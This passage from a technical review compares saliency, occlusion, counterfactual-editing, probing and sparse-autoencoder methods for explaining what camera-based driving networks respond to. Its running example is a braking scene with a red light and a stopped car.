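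Integrated gradients deal with the blank map by starting from a different image, the baseline $o'$, and adding up gradients on the way to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (o_i - o'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(o' + \alpha (o - o')\big)}{\partial o_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, one replaces the integral with an average over perhaps 20 to 300 blended images, each needing its own backward pass. The values add up to $F(o) - F(o')$, so the map divides up a known total. In the example, suppose the baseline has a green light and no car, and the inputs are $\ell$ and $c$. Then $\ell = c = \alpha$ along the path, each derivative is $1 - \alpha$, and the light and the car get one half each.

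However, if the baseline keeps the red light and removes only the car, both the car and the light get zero, because the network brakes fully in the baseline too. The map therefore depends on the baseline and is hard to interpret if the baseline isn't stated. A black image is a common baseline, but the factor $(o_i - o'_i)$ is then zero for any perfectly black pixel, whatever the network does with it, so much of a black car may go unmarked. An "all zeros" baseline can be ambiguous, since Gagvani and colleagues rescale pixel values so that zero means mid-grey, not black. The blended images can also look unlike anything in the training data.

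Grad-CAM works on the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, usually a late one. It was designed for classifiers, which have a score for each class, but any continuous output can take the place of that score:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M = \text{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k w_k A^k \Big)$$

The weight $w_k$ is the average gradient of $F$ over the $Z$ positions of feature map $k$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Evidence in favour of a class is usually enough to explain its score, but steering has two directions. With $F = 1/r$, ReLU keeps the image regions that push the steering to the right and removes those that push it to the left, so showing both requires maps for $F$ and $-F$.

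Grad-CAM takes about as much compute as a plain gradient, but its map is limited to the resolution of the layer it uses. In one of the NVIDIA networks from 2016, the last convolutional layer is 1 position high and 17 wide, so Grad-CAM on that layer could not separate a traffic light from the car beneath it. Grad-CAM also gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image. If one feature map responds to all vehicles, the saliency map can highlight parked cars along with the car that affected the network's output.

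Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the output value as the total relevance and hands it down from layer to layer. A neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ below it in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + \varepsilon_j}\, R_j$$

If the light contributed 3 and the car 1, the light gets three quarters of the relevance. If the contributions are 3 and −2, they sum to 1, and the shares become 3 and −2 times the relevance. The small term $\varepsilon_j$, which has the same sign as the sum it is added to, keeps such shares from becoming too large. The method is awkward for steering because $1/r$ is close to zero on a straight road, leaving little relevance to distribute. The map then consists mostly of positive and negative parts that cancel, or fades if $\varepsilon_j$ is large.

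| Method | What it needs | Cost of one map | On a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBackProp | Convolutional feature maps | Less than one forward pass | No direct equivalent |
| Plain gradient | A chosen output | One forward and one backward pass | Works unchanged |
| Grad-CAM | A chosen output and a layer with a spatial layout | About the same as a plain gradient | Needs a layer whose tokens still correspond to image patches |
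| Integrated gradients | A chosen output and a baseline | Tens to hundreds of passes | Works unchanged |
| LRP | A chosen output and a rule for every type of layer | One forward pass and one pass back | Needs extra rules for attention and normalisation |

Most recent planners are transformers, which cut the image into patches and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. Grad-CAM can treat the patch tokens as a grid until the network condenses them into a few tokens that each draw on the whole image. LRP's basic rule for weighted sums does not cover attention, which multiplies activations by one another.

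When a network uses several cameras, their saliency maps should share one scale. If software stretches each camera's map to run from 0 to 1, an irrelevant rear view will have a hot spot as bright as the one on the car ahead. Yang and colleagues use a shared scale by ranking regions across six cameras together. Some planners first merge the cameras into a view from above. Grad-CAM on that layer gives a heat map of the ground plan, which someone still has to trace back to the images.

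### Maps from recent driving networks

In *TuringPAI*, XPeng's Foundation Model Team (2026) applied integrated gradients to the six-second trajectory that a driving network plans from seven cameras. In a scene similar to the braking scene, a left turn at night, the map marked both the traffic signal and the rear wheel or taillights of the SUV ahead. This suggests that both affected the plan, but it doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. The maps also cover only the last of the four frames that the network receives from each camera. Something the network detects by comparing frames, such as a closing gap, might show up mainly in the other three.

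XPeng asked a narrower question, whether a compressed version of the network still used the same cues as the full one. The saliency maps for the two versions marked broadly similar objects, though the compressed version's maps marked less of the sky and buildings. Comparing two networks with one method is a sensible use of saliency maps, because many of the method's flaws affect both. But the similarity is rather weak evidence that the two versions use the same cues, since a method that mostly marked conspicuous objects would make any two networks look alike. XPeng describes the analysis as qualitative.

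Other teams draw stronger conclusions from saliency maps. *PRIMEDrive-CoT* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to several camera views, finds heat on leading vehicles and pedestrians, and concludes that these cues validate the reasoning behind the decisions. This conclusion treats a plausible map as a faithful one. Readers expect to see vehicles and pedestrians highlighted, but these objects are also large and high in contrast, which could explain the heat.

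Song and Hwang (2026), in *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets*, likewise report that Grad-CAM highlights vehicles and pedestrians after a new form of pretraining. Better evidence for their method is that the collision rate of a small planner, VAD-Tiny, fell from 0.51% to 0.19%. But the same pretraining raised the rate of the larger VAD-Base from 0.31% to 0.40%. Nobody could have predicted from Grad-CAM highlighting the right objects whether the collision rate would rise or fall.

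Yang and colleagues suspected that a planner is more likely to err when it relies on a small part of its view. To test this, they measured how concentrated each saliency map was, both within and across cameras. On scenes held back from fitting, these measures ranked a plan that led to a collision above one that didn't about 77% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Simple facts about the number and layout of objects did much worse. The tests were open-loop, and the method took about three to 21 minutes per sample, depending on the planner, so it can't yet provide warnings while a car is moving. Still, this is one of the few results in which saliency maps predict something a reader could check.

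### Signs of trouble

Some faults, such as a map that outlines every edge in the image, are visible without further experiment. In VisualBackProp, the last multiplication uses the first convolutional layer, which typically responds to edges, so fine detail in the map may come from that layer. *Deep Steering* (2017) applied a variant of the method to another steering network and counted the silhouette of a valley among the key evidence. The silhouette may help to predict where the road goes, or it may just be a strong edge. A map that looks like the output of an ordinary edge filter is a reason to suspect the method before crediting the network. Randomisation tests, which scramble the network's weights and recompute the map, can help to determine whether the method is at fault.

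Saliency maps can also show a false grid pattern. PilotNet's first three convolutional layers use 5 by 5 filters with a stride of 2, so neighbouring patches overlap unevenly when VisualBackProp scales a map up. A uniform map becomes a repeating pattern of 9s, 6s and 4s. Gradient maps can show grids for a similar reason, and maps from transformers can show the outlines of their patches.

Heat that stays at the centre of the image can have the same cause. In the NVIDIA network whose last layer is one position high, VisualBackProp at one point scales a map of three rows up to five. If the three rows are identical, the five come out in the ratio 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, regardless of the image. Dividing the value at each position by the number of patches that cover it would remove both this effect and the grid. Heat at the centre may also be genuine, because the road ahead is usually there. A simple check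 is to average the maps from a few hundred varied scenes. If the individual maps all look like the average, they explain little about any one scene.

The final normalisation always gives the brightest region the value 1, even if the whole image hardly affects the output, so it can hide how little a network uses its cameras. VAD's planned path depended far more on its speed reading than on its cameras, yet a normalised map for VAD would still have a bright spot somewhere, perhaps on a red light.

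The planner of Gagvani and colleagues receives the car's position, velocity and acceleration in two directions at 16 past moments, 96 numbers that a heat map of the image cannot show. Plain gradients and integrated gradients can also assign influence to these numbers. With integrated gradients, one can add up the influence of the image and of the motion separately and report both totals next to the map. The baseline again needs care, since a speed of zero means a stationary car, not missing information.

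The NVIDIA networks of 2016 received only the lower part of each camera image, so a traffic light above that part could not have influenced the steering directly.

A saliency map can mark several objects at once, as XPeng's maps did, but weaker factors fade when the strongest one sets the scale. Motzkus and Bernhard's objection that saliency maps highlight only the most prominent of several factors is therefore somewhat too strong. Factors without a location, such as rain or glare, are even harder to show. They change nearly every pixel a little, so their influence spreads thinly over the whole map even if they are the main reason the car slowed down.

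An absent object has no pixels to highlight. If the network drives on because no car is waiting at the junction, a heat map can at most mark the asphalt where a car would have been, which looks the same as a response to the road surface. Telling the two apart would require putting a car there and seeing whether the network brakes.

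## Changing the image and watching the driving output

Putting a car into an image, or taking one out, tests directly what a saliency map only estimates. The basic procedure is to run the network on the original image $o$, change something to get $o'$, run the network again with every other input held fixed, and compare:

$$\Delta = F(o) - F(o')$$

As with saliency maps, $F$ is the number to explain, such as braking strength or how far the planned path reaches in three seconds. A large $\Delta$ shows that the edit changed the output, but not that the car mattered, because removing a car may leave a grey rectangle, a smear or a shadow that the network may be responding to. More realistic edits reduce this problem, but they take more work and can introduce new faults.

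### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion, the crudest edit, slides a grey or black patch across the image and records $\Delta$ at each position. This gives a heat map of measured changes. But if the image shows both a red light and a stopped car, and the network would brake fully for either one, the map is as blank as the plain gradient, because a small patch hides only one of the two causes.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide many areas at once, in random combinations:

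1. Draw a coarse grid and set each cell to 1 with probability $p$, otherwise to 0.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, blending smoothly between cells, and crop it at a random offset. This gives a mask $M_i$.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, which darkens the areas near 0 to black, and run the network.
4. Repeat with $N$ masks, then average the masks, weighting each by the network's output.

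The value for a pixel $u$ is

$$S(u) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(o \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

If the masks contained only 0s and 1s, $S(u)$ would estimate the average output over all masks that leave pixel $u$ visible. Smooth blending produces values in between, so this interpretation is only approximate, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. The grid is coarse because masking each pixel separately would create noise that could itself change the output, and would require many more samples.

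RISE was designed for classifiers, whose outputs are probabilities, and may need an extra step for driving outputs. If the planned distance is around 20 metres under every mask, pixels that happened to stay visible in more masks get higher values. Subtracting the average output before weighting the masks largely fixes this.

If the masks hide the light and the car independently, each half of the time, the network that brakes fully for either cause will do so under every mask that leaves the light visible. The light's value is therefore 1, and so is the car's. A patch of sky gets 0.75, because three masks in four leave at least one cause visible. RISE thus scores both causes above the sky, while occlusion misses them.

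A more dangerous network brakes only if the light and the car are both visible. Its values are 0.5 for the light, 0.5 for the car and 0.25 for the sky. Normalising both networks' maps to run from 0 to 1 makes them identical, although this network would drive through a red light on an empty road and the other would stop.

LIME also runs the network on randomly masked images, but it hides superpixels (patches of similar colour) and fits a linear model that gives each patch one weight. If all four combinations of light and car count equally, the best linear fit for the network that brakes for either cause is

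$$B \approx 0.25 + 0.5\,\ell + 0.5\,c$$

Here $\ell$ and $c$ are 1 if the light and the car are visible and 0 if they are hidden. The fit predicts that hiding the car lowers the braking from 1.25 to 0.75, but it stays at 1. LIME normally gives more weight to images close to the original, which makes the coefficients of both cues smaller, because hiding only one cue has no effect. Petsiuk and colleagues object more generally that a linear model may misrepresent a complex network, and that superpixels may not match the regions that matter. A distant traffic light could easily end up in the same superpixel as the building behind it.

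What replaces the hidden part of the image also matters. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval piece of image on a plain background can look like a balloon to a classifier. Blurring avoids sharp edges, but networks can often fill in the missing detail from what remains. It works particularly poorly for hiding a red light because it leaves a red spot.

### Shifting what PilotNet's heat map marked

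In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues checked the VisualBackProp maps of PilotNet by moving parts of the image sideways without covering anything. They divided the pixels of each input image into two classes. The salient class contained every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold, plus a margin around those pixels. They added the margin because each position in a deep feature map depends on a wide area of the image, and they set its width to 30 pixels by experiment. The background class contained all remaining pixels.

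They then shifted the salient pixels, the background pixels or the whole image left or right by various distances, and plotted the median change in $1/r$ over 200 images. Shifting the salient pixels changed the steering in proportion to the distance, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. They concluded that the method "does indeed find the most important regions in the image for determining steering".

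The test improves on inspecting heat maps because it uses the steering output, which VisualBackProp never does. It also suits lane keeping, because shifting the lane lines sideways roughly reproduces what the camera records when the car drifts. Moving part of an image creates breaks along the boundary, but these probably don't explain the result, because shifting the background creates similar breaks and had little effect.

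The conclusion about "most important regions" is still too strong. PilotNet's input is 66 pixels high and 200 wide. If the team applied the margin at that resolution, a single marked spot at mid-height would grow to cover nearly every row, and the salient class could contain most of the image. Shifting equally large regions chosen at random or by a plain edge filter would have been a useful control. An edge filter also marks lane lines and might have passed the same test.

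The test also does not show which marked object mattered, because lane lines, parked cars and grass verges all moved together. The median could hide individual images in which the map was wrong. The result applies only to steering, so it gives no reason to trust a VisualBackProp map of a network that controls braking.

### Taking an object out of the scene

Removing one object at a time gets closer to the question of what a network braked for. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, define a risk object as one that influences the driver's behaviour, and look for it as follows:

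1. Detect and track every vehicle and pedestrian through three video frames, which cover about one second.
2. Run a model that outputs a confidence for "go" and one for "stop".
3. If the model predicts "stop", remove one object from all three frames, run it again, and repeat for every other object.
4. Select the object whose removal gives the highest confidence in "go".

The removal mostly happens inside the model. Its convolutional layers skip the pixels in the object's box and use the surrounding ones, and the model drops the object from its list of tracked objects. Painting over objects in the image itself was only a side check.

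The test used a Honda dataset with 104 hours of ordinary driving, in which annotators had marked the object that made the driver stop or swerve. Each score below is the percentage of frames in which the selected box matched the marked one, averaged over ten thresholds for how much the two boxes had to overlap.

| Situation | Test frames | Random choice of object | Attention map plus masking | Object removal |
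|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 311 | 15.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 84 | 7.1 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| Parked vehicle | 136 | 6.4 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Congestion | 99 | 5.5 | 62.7 | 81.0 |

Object removal did best in all four situations, though it barely beat attention with masking for crossing vehicles. The scores measure agreement with the human driver's reason, not faithfulness to the model. When the method selects a different object, the removal may have failed, or the model may rely on that object.

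The model was also built for this purpose and doesn't drive a car. During training, the team removed random objects from "go" scenes and kept the label "go", assuming that a driver who is going would still go with one object fewer. This raised the score for crossing vehicles from 34.4 to 43.0. They couldn't do the same with "stop" scenes without knowing which object had caused the stop.

Li and colleagues excluded stops at red lights from their evaluation, but they discuss a scene much like the braking scene, with a car stopped ahead and a red light. They note that removing the car need not change the behaviour, because the light is still red. Their method would still select an object, because it always picks the one whose removal gives the highest "go" confidence, even if removing the car raises that confidence only from 0.02 to 0.03. It would be safer to report a risk object only when its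 removal changes the prediction to "go", and otherwise to report that no single removal was enough.

A group of crossing pedestrians produced the opposite error. The method gave each of them a high risk score, although the car should still stop for the others if any one of them is absent. The team suspected that skipping one person's pixels also weakened the features of the people nearby. When they instead painted the pedestrians out of the image one at a time, the scores fell, as they should. This is some evidence that the removal method can make an object look like a cause when it isn't.

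### Searching for an image that reverses the decision

Occlusion and object removal begin with an edit and record the decision. A counterfactual method begins with the opposite decision and searches for a small, realistic edit that produces it. Usually it searches the latent space of a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image:

$$\min_z \; L\big(D(G(z)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, d(z, z_o)$$

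$D$ is the network to explain, $y$ is the other decision, and $z_o$ is the code that reproduces the original image. The loss $L$ is small when the new image leads to decision $y$, while the distance $d$ keeps the new code close to $z_o$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The new image looks realistic because $G$ has learned to produce images like those in its training data.

*STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, 2022) divides a driving scene into 20 kinds of region, such as road, car and traffic light, and gives each kind its own code for appearance. Its search can alter these codes but not the layout, so it can turn a light green or switch off a car's brake lights but cannot move or remove anything. A user can limit the search to chosen kinds of region. The search takes 100 optimisation steps per image.

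STEEX explained a binary classifier that predicts "move forward" or "stop/slow down" from one image. The classifier doesn't output steering, speed or a path, so the results don't automatically carry over to a driving policy. The search for a changed image reached the opposite decision in more than 99.5% of cases. Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. STEEX scored 58.8 on driving images, against 141.6 for an earlier method. It scored between 10.2 and 26.8 on face portraits, so street scenes were harder to generate.

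One of their examples closely resembles the braking scene. The image showed a red light and a stopped car ahead. The unrestricted search turned the light green and switched off the car's brake lights, and the classifier's decision changed to "move forward". It was unclear from this whether both changes were necessary. When the team restricted the search to the traffic light, the decision still changed, even though the stopped car was blocking the way. They rightly describe this as a potential safety problem.

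*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also allows objects to move, appear and disappear. Its generator builds each image from 40 "blobs", most of which correspond to an object or a part of the scene. Five numbers describe a blob's position, size and shape, and a separate code describes its appearance. If a blob's size falls to zero or below, its object disappears. The distance $d$ adds up the absolute changes over all blobs, which favours changing only a few of them.

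Before the search starts, OCTET has to find blobs that reproduce the original photograph. An encoder produces a first estimate, and optimisation improves it. The optimisation also keeps the classifier's internal features close to those for the photograph, because the explanation would make little sense if the reconstruction already changed the decision.

Zemni and colleagues used OCTET to explain classifiers that predict whether the car can move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. Depending on $\lambda$, about 80% to 100% of the searches reached the target decision. OCTET's images were more realistic than those from STEEX by the same measure, and it needed no labelled regions. In one scene, the car ahead seemed to be braking, but the classifier did not predict "stop". It predicted "stop" after the search moved that car closer and made its brake lights more visible. Adding brake lights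 on another vehicle had the same effect, which the team had not expected.

Such a search would need a different target for a planner that scores trajectories. Picking the best of thousands of paths gives no useful gradient, but the scores do, so the search could try to raise the score of the best path that drives on above that of the best path that stops. It would also have to generate consistent images for several cameras and frames, whereas STEEX and OCTET generate one image of 512 by 256 pixels.

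### Editing the images of working planners

Recent studies of planners mostly use diffusion models, image generators that can follow a written instruction or fill in a masked area. Gagvani and colleagues automated the process to test the features inside their planner. An object detector lists the objects in the front-camera image, and a vision-language model then proposes at most one edit from a fixed list. A diffusion editor makes the edit, and the planner runs again with the same past motion of the car and the same driving instruction. The pipeline skips scenes where none of the edits applies.

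Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, studied Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and AutoVLA, three driving models that write a reason before they plan a path. They removed the object named in that reason from every frame and every camera that showed it, so 425 removals required about 3,250 masks, which people checked and corrected.

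The team first compared three removal tools by having five people rate the results. ObjectClear scored highest, averaging 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. It can also erase effects outside the mask, such as shadows, reflections and glare. The team still discarded some results, such as those where the vehicle was gone but the red glow of its taillights remained. In the braking scene, that glow could be enough to keep a network braking.

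After the removals, none of the models' stated reasons mentioned the missing object, but their paths did not always match the new reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason for nudging right was a truck stopped on the left. With the truck removed, the stated manoeuvre changed to a nudge to the left, but the path stayed about the same. This suggests that the path did not depend on the truck. The car's recent motion is an obvious candidate for what it did depend on, but this result doesn't establish that.

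Manalu and colleagues judged these removals by inspection and describe individual cases, but do not report how far the paths moved on average. They did measure this for blanking the cameras, which moved the path of Alpamayo-1.5 by an average of 3.28 metres. Future studies could compare the effect of each removal with that figure. If removing a truck moves the path by 10 centimetres, for example, the truck accounts for very little of what the model takes from its cameras.

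All of these tests are open-loop, so they don't show whether the car would stop. Testing that requires a simulator or a world model (a network that generates the camera images that would follow from the car's actions).

### Four versions of the braking scene

If either the light or the car is enough to make a network brake, it will still brake when only one of them is removed, so the investigator also needs a version with neither. If the network brakes in that version too, it may be responding to something else in its input or, if the images were edited, to a trace left by one of the edits.

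The opposite result is also easy to misread. Suppose the network drives on when either the car is erased or the light is turned green. It then brakes only when both cues are present, so it would run a red light with no car ahead, even though it seems to respond well to both. An investigator who tried only the green light might report that the network "braked for the red light" and miss that it also needed the car.

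It helps to record scores as well as decisions. In the four versions, the toy planner from the discussion of saliency maps gives these scores:

| Version | Best path that stops | Driving through | Lead of stopping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light and car | 2 | −3 | 5 | Stop |
| Red light only | 3 | 1 | 2 | Stop |
| Car only | 2 | 1 | 1 | Stop |
| Neither | 3 | 5 | −2 | Drive through |

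Removing either cue leaves the decision unchanged but shrinks the lead, from 5 to 2 without the car and from 5 to 1 without the red light, so the planner uses both. Its decision is least secure when there is a car but no red light, which makes that version a good one for further tests, for example with unusual vehicles or poor lighting.

"Removing" a red light can mean turning it green, switching it off or erasing the whole signal, and each edit tests something different. Turning the light green removes a reason to stop but also adds a reason to go. If a network drives on at green but brakes when the signal is missing, its braking may depend on the absence of green rather than the presence of red. It is safest to try both edits and report the result of each.

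Some planners sample their paths at random, so two runs on the same image can differ. Manalu and colleagues used the same random seed for the original and edited inputs, and repeated the comparison with three seeds. The four versions also cover only one junction, so a general claim about the network requires repeating the test at many junctions and counting how often each pattern occurs.

### Faults in the edited images

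Masked images can be so unlike the training data that the network responds to the mask itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) shows that covering a small part of an image can make a convolutional classifier give a wrong answer, whichever part is covered. With masks like these, LIME's explanations became inconsistent and no better than random ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) discusses a photograph that a network labelled a crossword puzzle after random squares had been covered, a pattern that does resemble one. It also warns that filling an area with a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove the information there, because a grey patch in the exact shape of a car still shows the car's outline.

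One check is to put a patch of the same size and shape over something irrelevant, such as empty pavement. If the braking changes about as much as when the patch covers the car, the test has measured the effect of the patch rather than the effect of hiding the car. A second check is to repeat the test with black, grey and realistic fillings and trust only the results that agree. A developer could also train the network on masked images, as Li and colleagues did, but that produces a different network from the one being explained.

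An edit found by searching can be adversarial noise, a tiny change that alters a network's output but means nothing to a person. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent and differ only in the meaning of the change. A generator makes meaningless changes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Jacob and colleagues found that green or red gleams on buildings could reverse their classifier's decision. This may be a real weakness, since shop signs and reflections do put coloured light on buildings, or it may be an oddity that only a search through the classifier's gradients would find.

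To tell these apart, one can paste only the visible change, such as the green light, into the original image and run the network again. If the decision goes back to "stop", the new decision depended on changes elsewhere in the image. This check matters even for restricted searches, because the generator reproduces the rest of the scene with small errors. One can also make the same change with an editor that has no access to the network. Gagvani and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues use diffusion editors of this kind. Their edits can contain flaws, but nobody has optimised those flaws to change the planner's output.

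Editing one object can also make the scene incoherent. If an edit turns the light ahead red while the cross traffic is still waiting at its stop line, or green while cars are crossing, the network gets contradictory evidence. Often the editor has also missed a second signal at the junction, and earlier frames may show the old colour. The edit can also conflict with the car's motion. Turning a red light green when the car has been braking for three seconds is less plausible than turning a green light red when the car has approached at a steady speed, because lights do change as cars approach.

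Changing the cross traffic and second signal to match the light makes the scene coherent again, but no longer isolates the effect of the light. A good compromise is to run both versions, one with only the light changed and one with all three changed. If both lead to the same decision, the contradiction probably didn't matter. Choosing junctions without cross traffic avoids much of the problem. A simulator avoids more of it, because it can render the scene again with the other light or without the car, as Cercola and colleagues did with their obstacle, but simulated images differ from real ones.

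One decision can have several valid counterfactuals. "The car would have gone if the light had been green" and "the car would have gone if the leading car's brake lights had been off" can both be true of the same stop. The result of a search depends on its starting point, its distance measure and what its generator can change. Running a separate search for each kind of object gives a fuller answer. Reporting failed searches also helps, though a search may fail only because the generator could not make the necessary edit.

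Collecting counterfactuals from many scenes can show which causes recur. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) describes GIFT, which does this for a classifier that predicts whether the car can turn right. The classifier is deliberately flawed so that cars on the left also affect its answer. One language model describes how each counterfactual differs from the original image, and another turns the descriptions into a list of possible causes. The list for "cannot turn right" included stopped vehicles and red lights, but also many streetlights and a bright dashboard.

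GIFT then tests each candidate by adding it to images or removing it, and measuring how much the classification changes, from 0% to 100%. Dense traffic in the left lane, the planted flaw, scored 47%. Streetlights and dashboards were probably listed because the generator changed them along with other things, and this test can eliminate them. But the test relies on edited images too, so a low score can mean that the editor failed to add or remove the object convincingly.

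## Reading the features inside the network

A heat map can mark the rear of a stopped car without showing which property of the car mattered. The network may be responding to a vehicle, a pair of red lamps or any large dark shape in its lane, and the difference would affect how it behaves behind a white van with broken lights. Edited images can separate these possibilities, but only those that somebody thinks to test. Another approach is to find patterns in the activations between the image and the output that correspond to red lights or stopped cars, and change those patterns directly.

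### Counting neurons and training probes

One early use of internal activations came from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to steering networks by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test images activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output, scaled relative to its layer, exceeds 0.2. The team altered road images with rain, fog, blur and six other effects to raise coverage, and found thousands of steering errors in three networks from a public competition.

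Coverage can guide a search for faults, but it doesn't identify what any neuron responds to. It also averages each feature map into one number, so a filter that responds strongly to a small, distant traffic light may not count as activated. Later papers, including *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), re-examined whether coverage is a useful measure.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as "red light", from the activations of a finished network. In *Action-based Representation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate an expert driver in the CARLA simulator. They then trained a small network to predict, from the first network's activations, whether there was a red light, a vehicle hazard or a pedestrian hazard, and to predict the car's angle in its lane.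 A simple controller that used these predictions drove better than purely end-to-end networks. Imitating a driver can therefore leave useful information about lights and vehicles in a network's activations, even when the imitation training uses no labels for them.

Some properties are easy to predict from the raw input, so a successful probe may reveal little about the network. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore also trained the same probe on the raw input and counted only how much better it did on the network's features. Their policies receive vehicle positions and a map instead of camera images, and the probes predict where other vehicles will be one to four seconds later. In a cloned policy, the signal for a vehicle about to be involved in a collision became clear only in the last second.

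The team also altered the policy's internal representation of another vehicle, pushing it towards a different predicted position. The policy's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases. This is better evidence than a probe alone because it shows that the information affects later layers. But the team read the changed plan with a second probe and did not let the policy drive on it. They also had to leave out scenes with traffic lights, so the study can't help distinguish the effect of a light from that of a car.

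Probes can also predict driving failures. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran three planners in Bench2Drive and trained probes to predict a collision, a traffic violation or a departure from the route within the next two seconds. For the planner DriveTransformer, the probe scored a frame shortly before a failure higher than another frame 83% of the time, compared with 72% for a monitor that checks whether successive plans agree. When false alarms were limited to 5% of the other frames, however, both methods warned of only about half the failures. The probe doesn't change the planner, so its success shows that the activations contain signs of an upcoming failure, but not whether the planner uses them.

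### Learning a dictionary of features

Probes find only properties that someone has labelled. Looking at single neurons doesn't require labels, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping patterns of activation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these patterns by rewriting each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary.

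Tas and Wagner used sparse autoencoders in *Words in Motion* (2024) to refine their control of networks that forecast the movement of traffic. Two studies from 2026 apply the method to camera-based planners, one by Motzkus and Bernhard, from July, and one by Gagvani and colleagues, from October. The October study doesn't cite the July one, so the two are probably independent. Both follow roughly the same procedure:

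1. Choose a layer shortly before the planner scores its candidate paths, where the activations should combine everything the planner has taken from its inputs.
2. Train the autoencoder on the activations from many scenes, leaving the planner itself unchanged.
3. Name the features by looking at the scenes that activate them most.
4. Measure how much each feature affects the planner's outputs.
5. Switch a feature off or amplify it, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the planner.

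In the version that Gagvani and colleagues use, the autoencoder turns the activations $x$ (after normalising them) into a code $z$ and back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W x,\, k)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D z, \qquad \text{training minimises } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

Multiplying $x$ by the matrix $W$ gives one number for each feature. TopK keeps the $k$ largest of these and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. Each column of $D$ is the activation pattern for one feature. Suppose $k = 2$ and $W x = (5,\ 0.3,\ 4,\ -1)$. The code is then $(5, 0, 4, 0)$, and the approximation is five times the first pattern plus four times the third. If the first feature fires for red lights and the third for stopped cars, the code shows that the planner has detected both.

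Motzkus and Bernhard settled on a small dictionary of 256 features with 64 active at a time, while Gagvani and colleagues used a similarly small one of 384 with 24 active. The layer that Gagvani and colleagues study also has 384 numbers, so if the planner stores more features than that, some of them have to share a dictionary entry.

To trace features to outputs, Motzkus and Bernhard begin with a quick estimate from the gradient and then measure the most promising features exactly:

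$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i), \qquad I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\big)\big|\Big]$$

Here $f_h$ is one of the planner's outputs, such as its traffic-light score, and $\bar{z}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$. The exact measurement replaces the feature's activation with this average, reruns the scoring and records the average change. The researchers then discard the links that are weak compared with the strongest one for the same output, and call the remaining links a circuit. Because the exact measurement ignores the sign of the change, it doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers a score.

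Replacing one feature at a time has the same weakness as removing one object from an image. If two features both represent the stopped car, each can look unimportant because the other remains. Motzkus and Bernhard found several partly redundant features for a car ahead, so it is safer to switch off such features both individually and as a group.

In principle, this allows an internal version of the four-scene test, though neither study tried it. An investigator could switch off the light features, the car features, both or neither, and see in which cases the planner stops. The image would not change, so there would be no smears or leftover shadows.

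### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard studied two planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS scores the paths in a fixed vocabulary and has a separate output for each sub-score. iPad refines its own proposals and focuses on the overall score. In both planners, the layer they chose has one set of activations for each candidate path, so researchers can compare the features for stopping and for driving on within the same scene.

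In one scene where GTRS planned to drive straight on, a feature for yellow road markings at left turns was highly active. The planner had detected a possible left turn, and this lowered the score for going straight. An unsigned heat map would have highlighted the markings without showing that they supported a different path.

Several features fired for a car ahead, varying with its distance, type and colour. Together they influenced all of GTRS's scoring heads, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think GTRS has learned a correlation, because a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a traffic light. In the braking scene, the stopped car could therefore be affecting the score that is supposed to concern the light.

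The team changed these features and measured the result, which is fairly good evidence that the features influence the traffic-light score. The explanation is less certain, because the team computed the circuit from only the ten scenes that activated each feature most, and a feature that looks like "car ahead" in those scenes may also carry information about the junction. Editing the car out of the image while leaving the junction unchanged would help settle this. The correlation isn't always harmful, because a stopped car is decent evidence of a red light when a truck hides the signal.

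They also repeated the analysis for paths that would probably hit the car ahead. The same features influenced the collision scores much more strongly for these paths, as one would expect if the features represent a car ahead. This is a more convincing check of the label than a gallery of similar scenes.

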